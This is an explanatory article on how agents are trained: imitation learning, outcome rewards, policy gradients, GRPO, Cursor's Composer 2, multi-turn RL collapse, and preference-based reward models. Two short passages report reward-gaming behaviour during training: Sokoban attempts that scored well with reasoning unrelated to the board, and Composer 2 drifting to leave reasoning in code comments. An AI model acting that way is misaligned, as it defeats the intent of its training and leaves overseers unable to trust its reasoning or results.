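# Training signals for agents judged by their effects: alternatives to paired input-output supervision

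## What does paired supervision leave out when an agent acts?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as clicking a button, running a command or moving a robot arm. It sees the result of each action before choosing the next. The simplest way to train an agent is to record an expert doing the task and teach a model to reproduce the expert's action in each situation. This is paired supervision, because every training example pairs an input with the output to copy. People who work on agents also call it imitation learning, behaviour cloning or, for language models, supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations.

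Paired supervision treats acting as a form of prediction. Swamy's (2026) doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Efficient Interactive Learning*, starts from the difference between the two. A classifier that decides whether a photograph contains a cat has no effect on which photograph arrives next, but an agent's action affects what it encounters next, so a mistake alters the inputs for all its later choices. Most of what paired supervision leaves out follows from this feedback loop, although the best-known criticism of the method is weaker, at least under some conditions, than researchers believed for over a decade.

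### The vocabulary, by way of a flight booking

*Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an agent that books flights on a website. A user might ask for a direct flight from Boston to Denver on 3 March for under $300. Typing "Denver" into the destination box is an action, and the page that loads afterwards is an observation. The situation $s$ is everything the agent can use to choose its next action, which includes the request and all the pages and actions so far. The model acts as a policy, a rule that gives each possible action $a$ a probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ in that situation. An attempt (or rollout) is one complete run, from the request to a confirmed ticket or a dead end, and its length $T$ is the number of actions it contains.

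A reward is a number that scores an outcome, such as 1 if the right ticket ends up in the user's account and 0 otherwise. Real websites do not return such a number. Zhang and colleagues point out that a form can appear to go through without giving the agent any sign of whether it filled in each field correctly.

Paired supervision needs no reward. It needs demonstrations: recordings of an expert's situations and actions. Given $N$ recorded pairs $(s_i, a_i)$, training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the imitation loss

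$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i).$$

If the model gives the recorded click a probability of 0.9, that pair adds about 0.11 to the loss; at 0.5 it adds 0.69, and at 0.01 it adds 4.6. The loss reaches zero only when the model puts all its probability on the recorded action every time, and the formula has no term for whether anyone got to Denver.

A language model acts by writing a string of tokens (word fragments), usually after writing out some reasoning. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), which trains web agents on a stronger model's recordings, notes that the usual loss weights every token in a response equally, whether it belongs to the executed action or to filler in the reasoning. For example, the digit that sets a departure date gets the same weight as a filler word.

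People still use this loss because it gives a target at every step, needs no live website during training, and lets the agent start learning before it completes a booking by chance. Demonstrations can also teach skills that are hard to put into a formula. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

### Other routes to the same result

Suppose the expert set the date first and then filtered by price. An agent that filters by price first can end up with the same ticket. But if it gives the expert's recorded first click a probability of 0.05, its loss at that step is 3.0, the same as if it had favored booking a hotel and given the recorded click that same probability.

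This complaint is weaker when the demonstrations include both orders, because the model then lowers its loss by dividing its probability between them in the proportions the experts used. The penalty falls on routes that nobody recorded, though on a website with dozens of links per page that is most routes. Robots have a further problem because their actions are quantities such as angles and forces. If half the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, a model that minimises squared error learns the average and steers straight into the obstacle. *Physical AI* treats this averaging of distinct strategies as a separate failure from the drift into unfamiliar situations, with different remedies.

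WebShop, a simulated shopping site that has become a common test for agents, shows what it looks like to score the result instead. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, filled it with 1.18 million real products from Amazon and collected 12,087 written requests. The agent can type a search query or click a button on the page, and the attempt ends when it clicks "Buy". Each request describes a particular target product, but the reward compares the purchase with the request:

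$$r = r_{\text{type}} \cdot \frac{\text{matching attributes} + \text{matching options} + \text{price within limit}}{\text{requested attributes} + \text{requested options} + 1}.$$

The factor $r_{\text{type}}$ lowers the score for the wrong kind of product. One request is for black-and-blue sneakers that suit rainy weather, with soft soles, for under 90 dollars. It specifies two attributes, one option and a price, so the denominator is 4. A waterproof, soft-soled red pair for under 90 dollars would earn 3/4. Any pair that meets the whole description earns 1, even if the request was written about a different shoe.

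The reward is approximate, since it relies on text matching and a pool of 670 attributes that the researchers drew from product descriptions, but it still credits routes and purchases that no demonstrator tried. Yao and colleagues also trained an agent to imitate 1,012 human recordings. It earned full reward on 29.1% of the test requests, compared with 59.6% for expert shoppers, and the gap was widest in choosing options such as size and colour. The agent used the small language models of 2022, but the results show that success on this test can be measured separately from resemblance to a human shopper.

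### What the unrecorded actions would have done

A recording of a successful booking doesn't show the page that appears after someone enters an invalid date, because the expert entered a valid one. Zhang and colleagues' main objection to imitation is that the agent never observes what happens after a non-expert action, so it has little basis for recovering from one.

The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the recorded action. Suppose the model assigns that action 0.9. The loss is the same whether the remaining 0.1 goes to "sort by duration", which is harmless, or to "confirm purchase" for the wrong day, which may cost the user $300. A pretrained language model may well have learned from other text that the second action is worse, but the demonstrations provide no evidence of this.

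ALFWorld, the other test that recurs in this literature, makes the consequences of a bad action easy to see. It turns a set of simulated household chores into text (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020). An agent might have to find an apple, wash it at the sink and put it in the fridge. It reads short descriptions of what is in front of it and issues commands such as "open" or "put mug 1 on desk 2". There are six types of task and 3,553 training tasks. Another 140 tasks test the agent in rooms from the training set, and 134 test it in rooms it has never entered. The agent succeeds if the right object, in the right condition, ends up in the right place.

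When a command fails, the environment returns the message "Nothing happens". Shridhar and colleagues found that an agent which always picks its most probable command tends to repeat the failed one, because the message gives no hint of what went wrong. They worked around this by having the agent generate alternative commands after a failure. To do better, the agent would have to learn which commands fail and why, but recordings of a competent expert contain few failures.

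### How small errors compound

Researchers have developed the most theory about the third omission. When a mistake takes the agent to a page the expert never visited, the demonstrations don't show what to do there. The agent is then more likely to make another mistake and drift further from the pages the expert visited. Researchers call this distribution shift, meaning that the situations the agent meets in use differ from those in training.

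If an agent has an independent 1% chance of departing from the expert's action at each step, it stays on the demonstrated path throughout a 100-step task with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. To stay on the path 90% of the time, the agent would need an error rate of about 0.1% per step.

An agent can leave the path and still succeed, depending on how long it takes to get back. The table below gives the expected number of wrong steps at a 1% error rate in two extreme cases, along with a worst-case bound discussed next.

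| Steps in the task ($T$) | Chance of staying on the path | Wrong steps if the agent recovers at once | Wrong steps if it never recovers | Worst-case bound ($T^2\varepsilon$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5 | 10.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 37% | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |
| 200 | 13% | 2 | 114.3 | 400 |

If an agent recovers immediately from each error, it makes ten times as many errors on a task ten times as long. If it doesn't recover, lengthening the task from 10 steps to 100 multiplies its errors by about seventy.

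The bound appears in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* by Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), who took it from earlier work by two of them. Suppose a task lasts $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let $\varepsilon$ be the imitator's average error rate in the situations that the expert visits. Then the imitator's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most $T^2\varepsilon$. This is because the chance of making any mistake over $T$ steps is at most $T\varepsilon$, and a mistake can add at most $T$ to the total cost, since at most $T$ steps remain and each costs at most 1.

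The bound is pessimistic because $\varepsilon$ describes the agent's behaviour only on the expert's path. It therefore has to cover an agent that does everything wrong once it leaves that path, in a task where it cannot recover. Such tasks exist, and quadratic growth does occur in them. Booking a flight is mostly more forgiving, because the agent can fix a wrong date in two clicks until it buys a non-refundable ticket.

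Ross and colleagues also give a bound for tasks where the expert can recover from the agent's mistakes. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the agent has error rate $\varepsilon$ in the situations it reaches itself, its excess cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, which grows only linearly in $T$ when $u$ is small. Keeping $\varepsilon$ low generally means having the expert label the agent's own attempts. Ross and colleagues' algorithm DAgger does this, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) proposes it for language models.

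A constant error rate is too optimistic an assumption for some current agents, because errors in their history make further errors more likely. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers planted errors in a language model's history and measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was, and larger models were just as susceptible. Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show the effect.

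There is also direct evidence of drift in coding agents. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) examines two models, of 7 and 32 billion parameters, trained to repair software by imitating Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers ran each model 50 times on each of 10 problems and used a text-embedding model to compare the student's histories with the expert's. The histories diverged as attempts went on. Some of this divergence is probably just accumulation, since a history keeps every earlier difference, including harmless ones. The measurement establishes that imitators leave their training distribution, but it provides less evidence about how much this hurts their performance.

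### Conditions under which imitation avoids the growth

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the quadratic bound does not imply that learning from recordings alone is fundamentally worse on long tasks than learning with an expert available to consult. That had been the usual conclusion for years. The classical argument derives the possible consequences of a given per-step error rate, whereas they analyzed how far the imitator falls short of the expert as the task gets longer and the number of demonstrations stays fixed.

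Take an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$J(\pi^\star) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R \cdot \frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $J$ is expected total reward, $\pi^\star$ the expert, $\hat\pi$ the imitator, $n$ the number of complete demonstrations, and $R$ the most reward a single attempt can earn. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that the model could represent, a measure of how much there is to learn. The task length is missing from the right-hand side. Twice as many demonstrations halve the bound, and a task twice as long leaves it alone, provided that:

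- the model can represent the expert's policy exactly;
- the same parameters choose the action at every step, as in a transformer, since otherwise $\log|\Pi|$ itself grows with $T$;
- total reward has a ceiling that does not rise with length. A booking that pays 1 for success qualifies. If every step can earn a point, then $R = T$ and the bound grows linearly, which still beats the square;
- training minimises the logarithmic loss given above, which is what language-model training does by default.

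The key step in the proof is to compare whole attempts. If the expert and the imitator start from the same page, they face the same situations until they first disagree. The probability that they disagree somewhere is therefore the same whichever of them is acting, and the expert's recordings are enough to estimate it. A disagreement lowers the imitator's total reward by at most $R$, however early it happens. The loss sums logarithms over a whole demonstration, so minimising it maximises the probability of entire recorded attempts.

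This changes the 37% figure's premise that the error rate stays at 1% as tasks get longer, but not its arithmetic. In this setting, the demonstrations control the chance of going wrong anywhere in an attempt. For that chance to hold steady over more steps, either the per-step error rate must fall or the errors must be concentrated in a few attempts. Longer demonstrations also contain more recorded actions to learn from, which Foster and colleagues suggest is why longer tasks sometimes even help.

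Their experiments fit the theory. They gave the imitator the same network architecture as the expert, so that it could in principle represent the expert, and varied the length from 50 to 500 steps. The shortfall barely changed with length in a simulated walking task and shrank slightly in the Atari game BeamRider. As the theory predicts, it grew in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences require a more complex expert and the size of the expert's weights rose with length. The bracket task may be the more important case for agents, because a 500-step software repair is usually a harder problem than a 50-step one, whereas walking for 500 steps takes the same skill as walking for 50.

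The other conditions can fail too. If the expert varies its choices, as people booking flights do, the bound shrinks with $1/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $1/n$, and with rewards at every step the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. A small model that learns from a much stronger one may be unable to represent it. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in this case, any training objective that adds up losses token by token can do worse than the best available model by a factor proportional to the length of the sequence. Another estimator avoids this growth in principle but requires too much computation to be practical.

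Robots are the hardest case for the optimistic view. An imitator choosing from a finite set of clicks can match the expert exactly, but one producing continuous angles and forces will always be slightly off. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed systems in which disturbances die out by themselves and the expert is smooth and predictable, yet any similarly smooth, predictable imitator makes errors that grow exponentially with the length of the task. On one such system, sending no control signal beat every policy they trained. Committing to several actions at a time reduced the errors, as did using diffusion policies, which generate actions by a randomised process. Sufficiently varied demonstrations can avoid the problem. These systems were designed as worst cases, and the walking task of Foster and colleagues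 showed no such growth in errors even though it also has continuous actions. *Physical AI* also cites tasks that robots learned from human demonstrations after the reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison had failed.

Compounding error is a real risk, but its size depends on the task, the model and the data, so it is a poor general argument against imitation. The other two omissions are harder to fix. Foster and colleagues bound the imitator's distance from the expert, but the expert may perform poorly. Even an imitator that matches the expert exactly has no evidence about more efficient routes that nobody recorded, or about the effects of buttons the expert never pressed.

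### Where else a training signal can come from

The alternatives differ mainly in who or what supplies the missing information. They can be combined freely, and many systems start with imitation and add one or more of them later.

| Source | In the flight example | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| The final result | A program, the verifier, checks whether the right ticket is in the account | An outcome reward raises the probability of the actions in successful attempts |
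| Judgments by people or models | A reviewer prefers one of two bookings, grades one against written criteria, or scores a single click | The judgments serve as rewards, or train a reward model that predicts them |
| The environment's responses | An error message follows an invalid date | The model learns to predict the response, which needs no label and no reward |
| Recordings without actions | A screen video shows a booking but includes no log of the clicks | The model predicts what comes next, or infers the missing actions |
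| The agent's own goals | The agent sets out to reach the seat map and checks whether it got there | Reaching the goal earns a reward that no designer specified for that task |
| Corrections to attempts | An expert supplies the right click on a page that the agent reached by mistake | The corrected pairs extend imitation to situations from the agent's own attempts |

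## How can a final result train the actions that led to it?

When an agent makes a booking, a verifier gives one number for the whole task after the last click, rather than a target for every click as in paired supervision. Training has to turn that number into a change in the probability of each action the agent took.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest check compares the agent's answer with a known one. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) accept only exact matches. This takes almost no compute but can reject a correct answer that is worded differently.

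Other checks test the effects of the agent's work. *BIRD-RL* (2026) trains agents to write and debug database commands on 5,000 tasks across 13 subject areas, with rewards based on running the agent's final commands. Because commands can alter the database, the training software gives each attempt its own copy and resets it after changes. In AppWorld, an agent operates simulated everyday apps by writing Python. Hidden unit tests (short programs that each check one condition) then inspect the final state of the apps.

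Suppose four tests check a booking's city, date, price and passenger name, and the agent gets only the date wrong. The reward could be the fraction of tests passed, 0.75, or 0 because the booking is useless. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, train on AppWorld with the all-or-nothing reward, because partial credit can reinforce an approach that will never work. The advantage of partial credit is that it distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt.

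All these checks require a result that a program can verify. A holiday itinerary has no unit test, so agents that write itineraries need a different kind of grader.

### Copying the successful attempts

The simplest way to use a verifier is rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The agent attempts each task several times, the verifier discards the failures, and the model trains on the rest with the ordinary imitation loss. Because the demonstrations come from the agent, they can include solutions no expert recorded and recoveries from the agent's own mistakes.

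Training results depend on how recent the attempts are. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the AI company DeepSeek, compares training on samples from the starting model with training on fresh samples from the model as it changes. On mathematics problems, the two methods perform about equally at first, but fresh samples give clearly better results later, when the model has changed enough that the starting model's answers are a poor guide to its current behaviour.

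Many systems use rejection-sampling fine-tuning as a warm-up for reinforcement learning. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this first step mostly improves the agent's ability to interact correctly with its environment. More than 100 rounds of reinforcement learning follow, and the final agent solves 39.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real software issues.

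Training only on successful attempts wastes data. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the model learns nothing from the other six. The training data also favors easy tasks, which is roughly the reverse of what the agent needs. A task the agent solves on all eight attempts contributes eight examples, while a hard one that it solves once contributes one.

### The policy gradient

Reinforcement learning starts from the quantity that matters, the average reward. Let $\tau$ be a complete attempt, $R(\tau)$ its reward and $P_\theta(\tau)$ the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ produces it. The average reward is

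$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau).$$

Training needs the gradient of $J$, the direction in which to change the parameters so that $J$ rises fastest. Ordinary neural-network training finds a gradient by tracing how a small change in the parameters alters the output. This can't be done through a website, because nobody has a formula for how the site responds, and its responses come in jumps, as when a click either lands on a button or misses it. But the parameters affect only how likely each attempt is, not the reward that a given attempt earns, so $R(\tau)$ never needs differentiating. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, derives the rest in three steps.

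1. Only the probabilities depend on $\theta$, so $\nabla J = \sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\nabla P_\theta(\tau)$.
2. The derivative of $\log x$ is $1/x$, so $\nabla P_\theta(\tau) = P_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla \log P_\theta(\tau)$. Substituting this turns the sum into an average over attempts, which the agent can estimate by making some.
3. The probability of an attempt is the probability of its first situation, multiplied at each step by the agent's probability of its action and the environment's probability of its response. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The environment's terms don't contain $\theta$, so their gradients are zero and they drop out.

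What remains is the policy gradient:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right].$$

The formula works even when the environment is unknown. Suppose a booking page has two buttons, and the agent presses the first with probability $p$ and the second otherwise. The booking succeeds 80% of the time after the first button and 30% of the time after the second, so the overall success rate is $0.8p + 0.3(1-p)$, which rises by 0.5 per unit of $p$. The formula estimates this slope without using either percentage. It contributes $1/p$ when the first button leads to success, $-1/(1-p)$ when the second does, and nothing after a failure. The average contribution is $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$, the correct slope.

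The formula sums the same $\log\pi$ terms as the imitation loss, each multiplied by the reward. When the reward is 1 or 0, using the formula therefore means imitating only the successful attempts, so rejection-sampling fine-tuning on fresh attempts is close to a plain policy gradient.

The loss in a policy-gradient program resembles a supervised loss, which can mislead people used to supervised training. OpenAI warns that this loss does not measure performance. Its gradient is correct only when computed on attempts by the current model, and lowering the loss on an old batch usually makes the agent worse.

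### Baselines and the critic

The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. A standard remedy is to subtract a baseline, such as the average success rate, from the reward, so that training reinforces actions that lead to better results than usual.

Subtracting a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged if the baseline doesn't depend on the action chosen. The probabilities of all the actions in a situation must sum to 1, so raising some lowers others, and the average of $\nabla\log\pi$ over the agent's own choices is zero. Multiplying that average by the baseline still gives zero. In the two-button example with $p = 0.5$, the variance of a single-attempt estimate is 1.95. Subtracting the average success rate of 0.55 cuts it to 0.74, so the agent needs about 60% fewer attempts for the same precision.

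A better baseline changes with the situation. The value function $V(s)$ is the average reward the agent earns from situation $s$ onward, and a critic is a second model that learns from the agent's attempts to predict this value. An action's advantage is its result minus the baseline. If the critic estimates a 60% chance that the booking will succeed before a click and a 20% chance after it, that click gets an advantage of about −0.4, even if the agent later completes the booking.

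The best-known algorithm with a critic is PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced at OpenAI. PPO takes several training steps on each batch of attempts, which saves computation but risks pushing the model too far on stale data. To limit this, it compares the new probability of each action with the old one. Calling that ratio $\rho_t$ and the estimated advantage $\hat A_t$, PPO maximises the average of

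$$\min\left(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\right).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, if an action has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.10, raising its probability above 0.12 no longer improves the objective. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs of each, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The clipped version averaged 0.82. Without clipping or any penalty, the average was −0.39.

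### Comparing attempts at the same task

For a language model, the critic is usually another model of about the same size, and it has to learn the value of every token from a reward that arrives only at the end. GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, does without it. The model attempts the same task several times, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. The advantage of attempt $i$ is

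$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma},$$

where $\bar R$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its rewards. Every token the model wrote in the attempt receives this same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and adds a penalty (the KL term) that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself.

Suppose two of eight booking attempts succeed. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each success gets a weight of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$ and each failure gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Training raises the probability of every action in the two successes. It also lowers the probability of every action in the six failures, though less strongly, whereas rejection sampling would have discarded those failures.

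| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a successful attempt more strongly when success is rare. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so the task provides no reward signal.

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO saves the memory that a critic would occupy but usually needs many more samples per task, because an attempt's score is informative only when compared with the scores of other attempts at the same task.

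In small text environments the gains can be very large. Xi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using eight attempts per task, and its success rate on ALFWorld's household tasks rose from 13.2% to 91.8%. On questions that require a search engine, it rose only from 23.7% to 41.8%. These scores were measured in the environment the model trained in, and transfer to other environments was much weaker.

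### Composer 2

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes outcome training at industrial scale. Composer 2 is the model behind the agent built into Cursor's code editor. The company started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion parameters, continued its pretraining on mostly code, and then gave it a short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

For reinforcement learning, Cursor tried to reproduce the conditions in which customers use the agent. Each attempt runs on its own virtual machine with a full development environment. The agent has the same tools as in the product, including file editing, a command line and code search. To make those tools behave realistically, Cursor runs a second copy of its production servers just for training. The reward depends on how correct and concise the code is and how well it follows good engineering practice.

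The algorithm is related to GRPO. It uses a fixed number of attempts per task, and the model never trains on the same task twice. Cursor dropped the part of the original formula that divides each attempt's contribution by its length, because this biases training with respect to length. It also dropped the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, which can magnify small differences. Suppose eight attempts are all correct, but one scores 0.99 instead of 1 because it is slightly wordier. Its reward is only about 0.009 below the mean, but dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the only failure among the eight.

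Long tasks produce more text than Composer 2 can handle at once, so it periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The final reward applies to every token in the chain, including the summaries. Summaries that omit a crucial detail tend to precede failure, so training makes such summaries less likely, without anyone having to define what a good summary contains.

Because correct code alone did not make the product pleasant to use, Cursor added rewards for style and communication and penalties for leaving to-do items unfinished. It also added a length penalty that rises steeply at first and then flattens, so that extra effort is penalised more on easy tasks than on long ones. During training, the model sometimes began to leave long reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal. Cursor occasionally added further rewards in response to such behaviour.

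Composer 2 scored 61.3% on CursorBench, a private test that Cursor built from its own engineers' sessions, up from 36.0% for Kimi K2.5. The typical task there changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on two common public tests. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3% to 61.7%. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual is less certain. Cursor measured 65.1% for Kimi K2.5 and 73.7% for Composer 2, but Kimi's developers report 73.0% for their model with their own setup. Outcome training probably doesn't account for all of these gains, because the comparisons combine the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning. In a side experiment on a smaller model, Cursor found that more pretraining on code led to higher rewards later.

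In Cursor's reinforcement learning run, the model's average performance rose, and so did its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a model more consistent at what it could already do occasionally, but in that case the chance of at least one success should have stayed flat.

### Why training over many turns collapses

Academic experiments show that this kind of training breaks easily. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models in four environments: a one-step choice between two gambles, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, a walk across a slippery frozen lake, and WebShop. The models had 0.5 billion parameters, or 3 billion for WebShop. Training lasted 100 to 200 rounds, and each round used 8 starting points with 16 attempts of up to five turns from each.

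With both PPO and GRPO, performance on the gambling task and Sokoban improved early and then collapsed. PPO collapsed later and reached higher scores on these tasks, probably because its critic smooths the signal. GRPO was more stable on Frozen Lake, perhaps because random slips make the value of a position hard to predict. Both methods worked on WebShop, where the model started out fairly competent.

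Wang and colleagues call the collapse an "Echo Trap". Early in training the model reasons in varied ways about each problem, but later it repeats a few phrases that happened to earn reward. Warning signs appear well before the average reward falls. In the PPO run on the frozen lake task, the spread of rewards within groups fell sharply around round 40, while the average reward did not fall until about round 90. By then the gradients were spiking, and runs rarely recovered after that.

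The remedy was to train only on the starting points where the agent's results varied most. On the frozen lake with PPO, keeping the most variable 75% of starting points delayed the collapse from round 100 to round 140, and keeping 50% prevented it throughout the run. The filtering helped less with GRPO.

In Sokoban, the average length of the model's reasoning also fell from 307 tokens to 90 over 200 rounds. Some attempts earned high rewards even though their reasoning did not match the board, because the reward depended on the result.

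A follow-up paper, *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), gives a mechanism for this. When all the attempts in a group score alike, the reward contributes almost nothing to the update, but the KL term and a similar term that encourages randomness keep their full strength. These terms ignore the task, so over time they make the reasoning depend less on it. The output can still look diverse, which is why the usual measure of randomness doesn't detect the problem. *RAGEN-2* tested the idea by sorting tasks by the variance of their rewards and training four separate models, each on one quarter of the tasks. Performance fell steadily from the model trained on the highest-variance quarter to the one trained on the lowest. Filtering out low-variance tasks raised a PPO-trained model's success in Sokoban from 12.9% to 28.9%, although it lowered a GRPO-trained model's result on the frozen lake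 by 3 points.

Other papers explain the instability differently. *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026) traces it to training that over-amplifies the control tokens in tool calls, and finds that alternating reinforcement learning with supervised training helps. *RTPO* (2026) reports that models which improve on short workflows often get worse as the number of turns grows, and attributes this partly to updates that lag behind the current model. These explanations are compatible, and no single fix has emerged. Wang and colleagues got better results after removing the KL term, whereas Pu and colleagues consider it essential when a small pool of tasks is reused many times. Composer 2 trained without a reported collapse, but it had a far stronger starting model and fresh tasks throughout.

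### The cost of rare success

An outcome reward is sparse: it arrives once per attempt, and on hard tasks it is nearly always zero. GRPO learns from a group only if the group contains both a success and a failure. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, Pu and colleagues note that a group of $n$ attempts is mixed with probability

$$1 - p^n - (1-p)^n.$$

An agent that solves a task 5% of the time has a 34% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts, and an 81% chance in 32. Using more attempts per task, and no demonstrations or partial credit, researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model that completed 86.9% of AppWorld's standard test tasks, over 50 percentage points more than before training. They argue that earlier researchers who dropped the hardest tasks as harmful had made too few attempts at them.

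That is good evidence that sparse rewards can be enough, but only where the agent sometimes succeeds by itself. By the same formula, a group needs about 160 attempts to have an 80% chance of being mixed when the success rate is 1%, and about 1,600 when it is 0.1%. Each attempt in AppWorld involves dozens of turns. If the agent never succeeds, no group size helps, which is one reason so many systems begin with demonstrations.

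### The cost of not knowing which action mattered

The other main problem is credit assignment. Suppose the agent enters the wrong date, notices, corrects it and buys the right ticket. GRPO gives the mistake and the correction the same +1.73. With enough attempts, training should still discourage the mistake, because attempts that contain it ought to fail more often. But if the agent almost always recovers, the difference in failure rate is small, and training does little to remove the mistake.

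Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) report experiments that fit this account in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. They used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks where they could also score individual actions. They scored these by exact calculation in a frozen-lake task and by unit tests in a multi-turn coding task. During training on the coding task, the average reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while the average score for individual steps fell by 0.097. In identical situations, the trained model chose the better action only 46.8% of the time in the coding task and 42.8% of the time in the frozen-lake task.

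The result reversed when the researchers inserted a wrong action and let both models continue. The trained model then chose the better next action in about two thirds of cases and finished 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the original. Outcome training therefore taught the model to recover from mistakes, a skill that recordings of a competent expert rarely show.

But recovery uses up turns, so as Zhu and colleagues tightened the turn limit, the trained model's advantage shrank, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. Relying on recovery is also risky when an action can't be undone, such as paying for a non-refundable ticket. Accurate scores for each step largely fixed the problem on the frozen lake task, where a program can calculate the value of every move, but few real tasks allow that calculation.

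## How do human comparisons become a reward?

A traveller can usually pick the better of two holiday itineraries, even though no program can check how good they are. People can often make such comparisons for tasks they couldn't perform themselves. For example, someone who doesn't know what joint forces a backflip requires can still tell which of two simulated robots came closer to doing one.

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) argues against relying on imitation alone because a demonstrator has to know the task and perform it well, while an annotator only has to judge outcomes. Demonstrations are barely possible for some robots, such as one with many joints and a non-human shape, an example given in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017).

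Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons rather than absolute scores because they found that people were much more consistent when comparing clips. People still disagree, though. For *R2S-Eval* (2026), the same three annotators compared 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings and agreed unanimously on 78.5% of the pairs in one and 80.0% in the other, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. Any method that learns from comparisons therefore has to handle some contradictory labels.

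### From choices to scores

The usual method relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A reward model gives each attempt a score $r$. The probability that a person prefers attempt A to attempt B depends only on the difference between the scores:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If one itinerary scores 2.5 and another 1.5, the difference is 1, and $1/(1 + e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$. The model therefore predicts that about 73 of every 100 judgments will favour the first itinerary.

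Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If A is the attempt that the person preferred in each pair, the loss is

$$L(r) = -\sum_{(A,B)} \log \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big).$$

Training the judge on human comparisons is itself paired supervision, with two attempts as the input and the person's choice as the target. But the agent never receives a correct action to copy.

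| $r(A) - r(B)$ | Predicted chance that A wins | Loss if the person picks A | Loss if the person picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 4.02 |

Contradictory labels help set the gap between two scores. If A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with B, the total loss is lowest when their scores differ by about 1. If A always wins, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so researchers usually add a penalty that keeps the scores from becoming extreme. A careless wrong label on an obvious pair can also produce a very large loss. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. The predicted probability then stays between 5% and 95%, and no single label can add more than about 3.0 to the loss.

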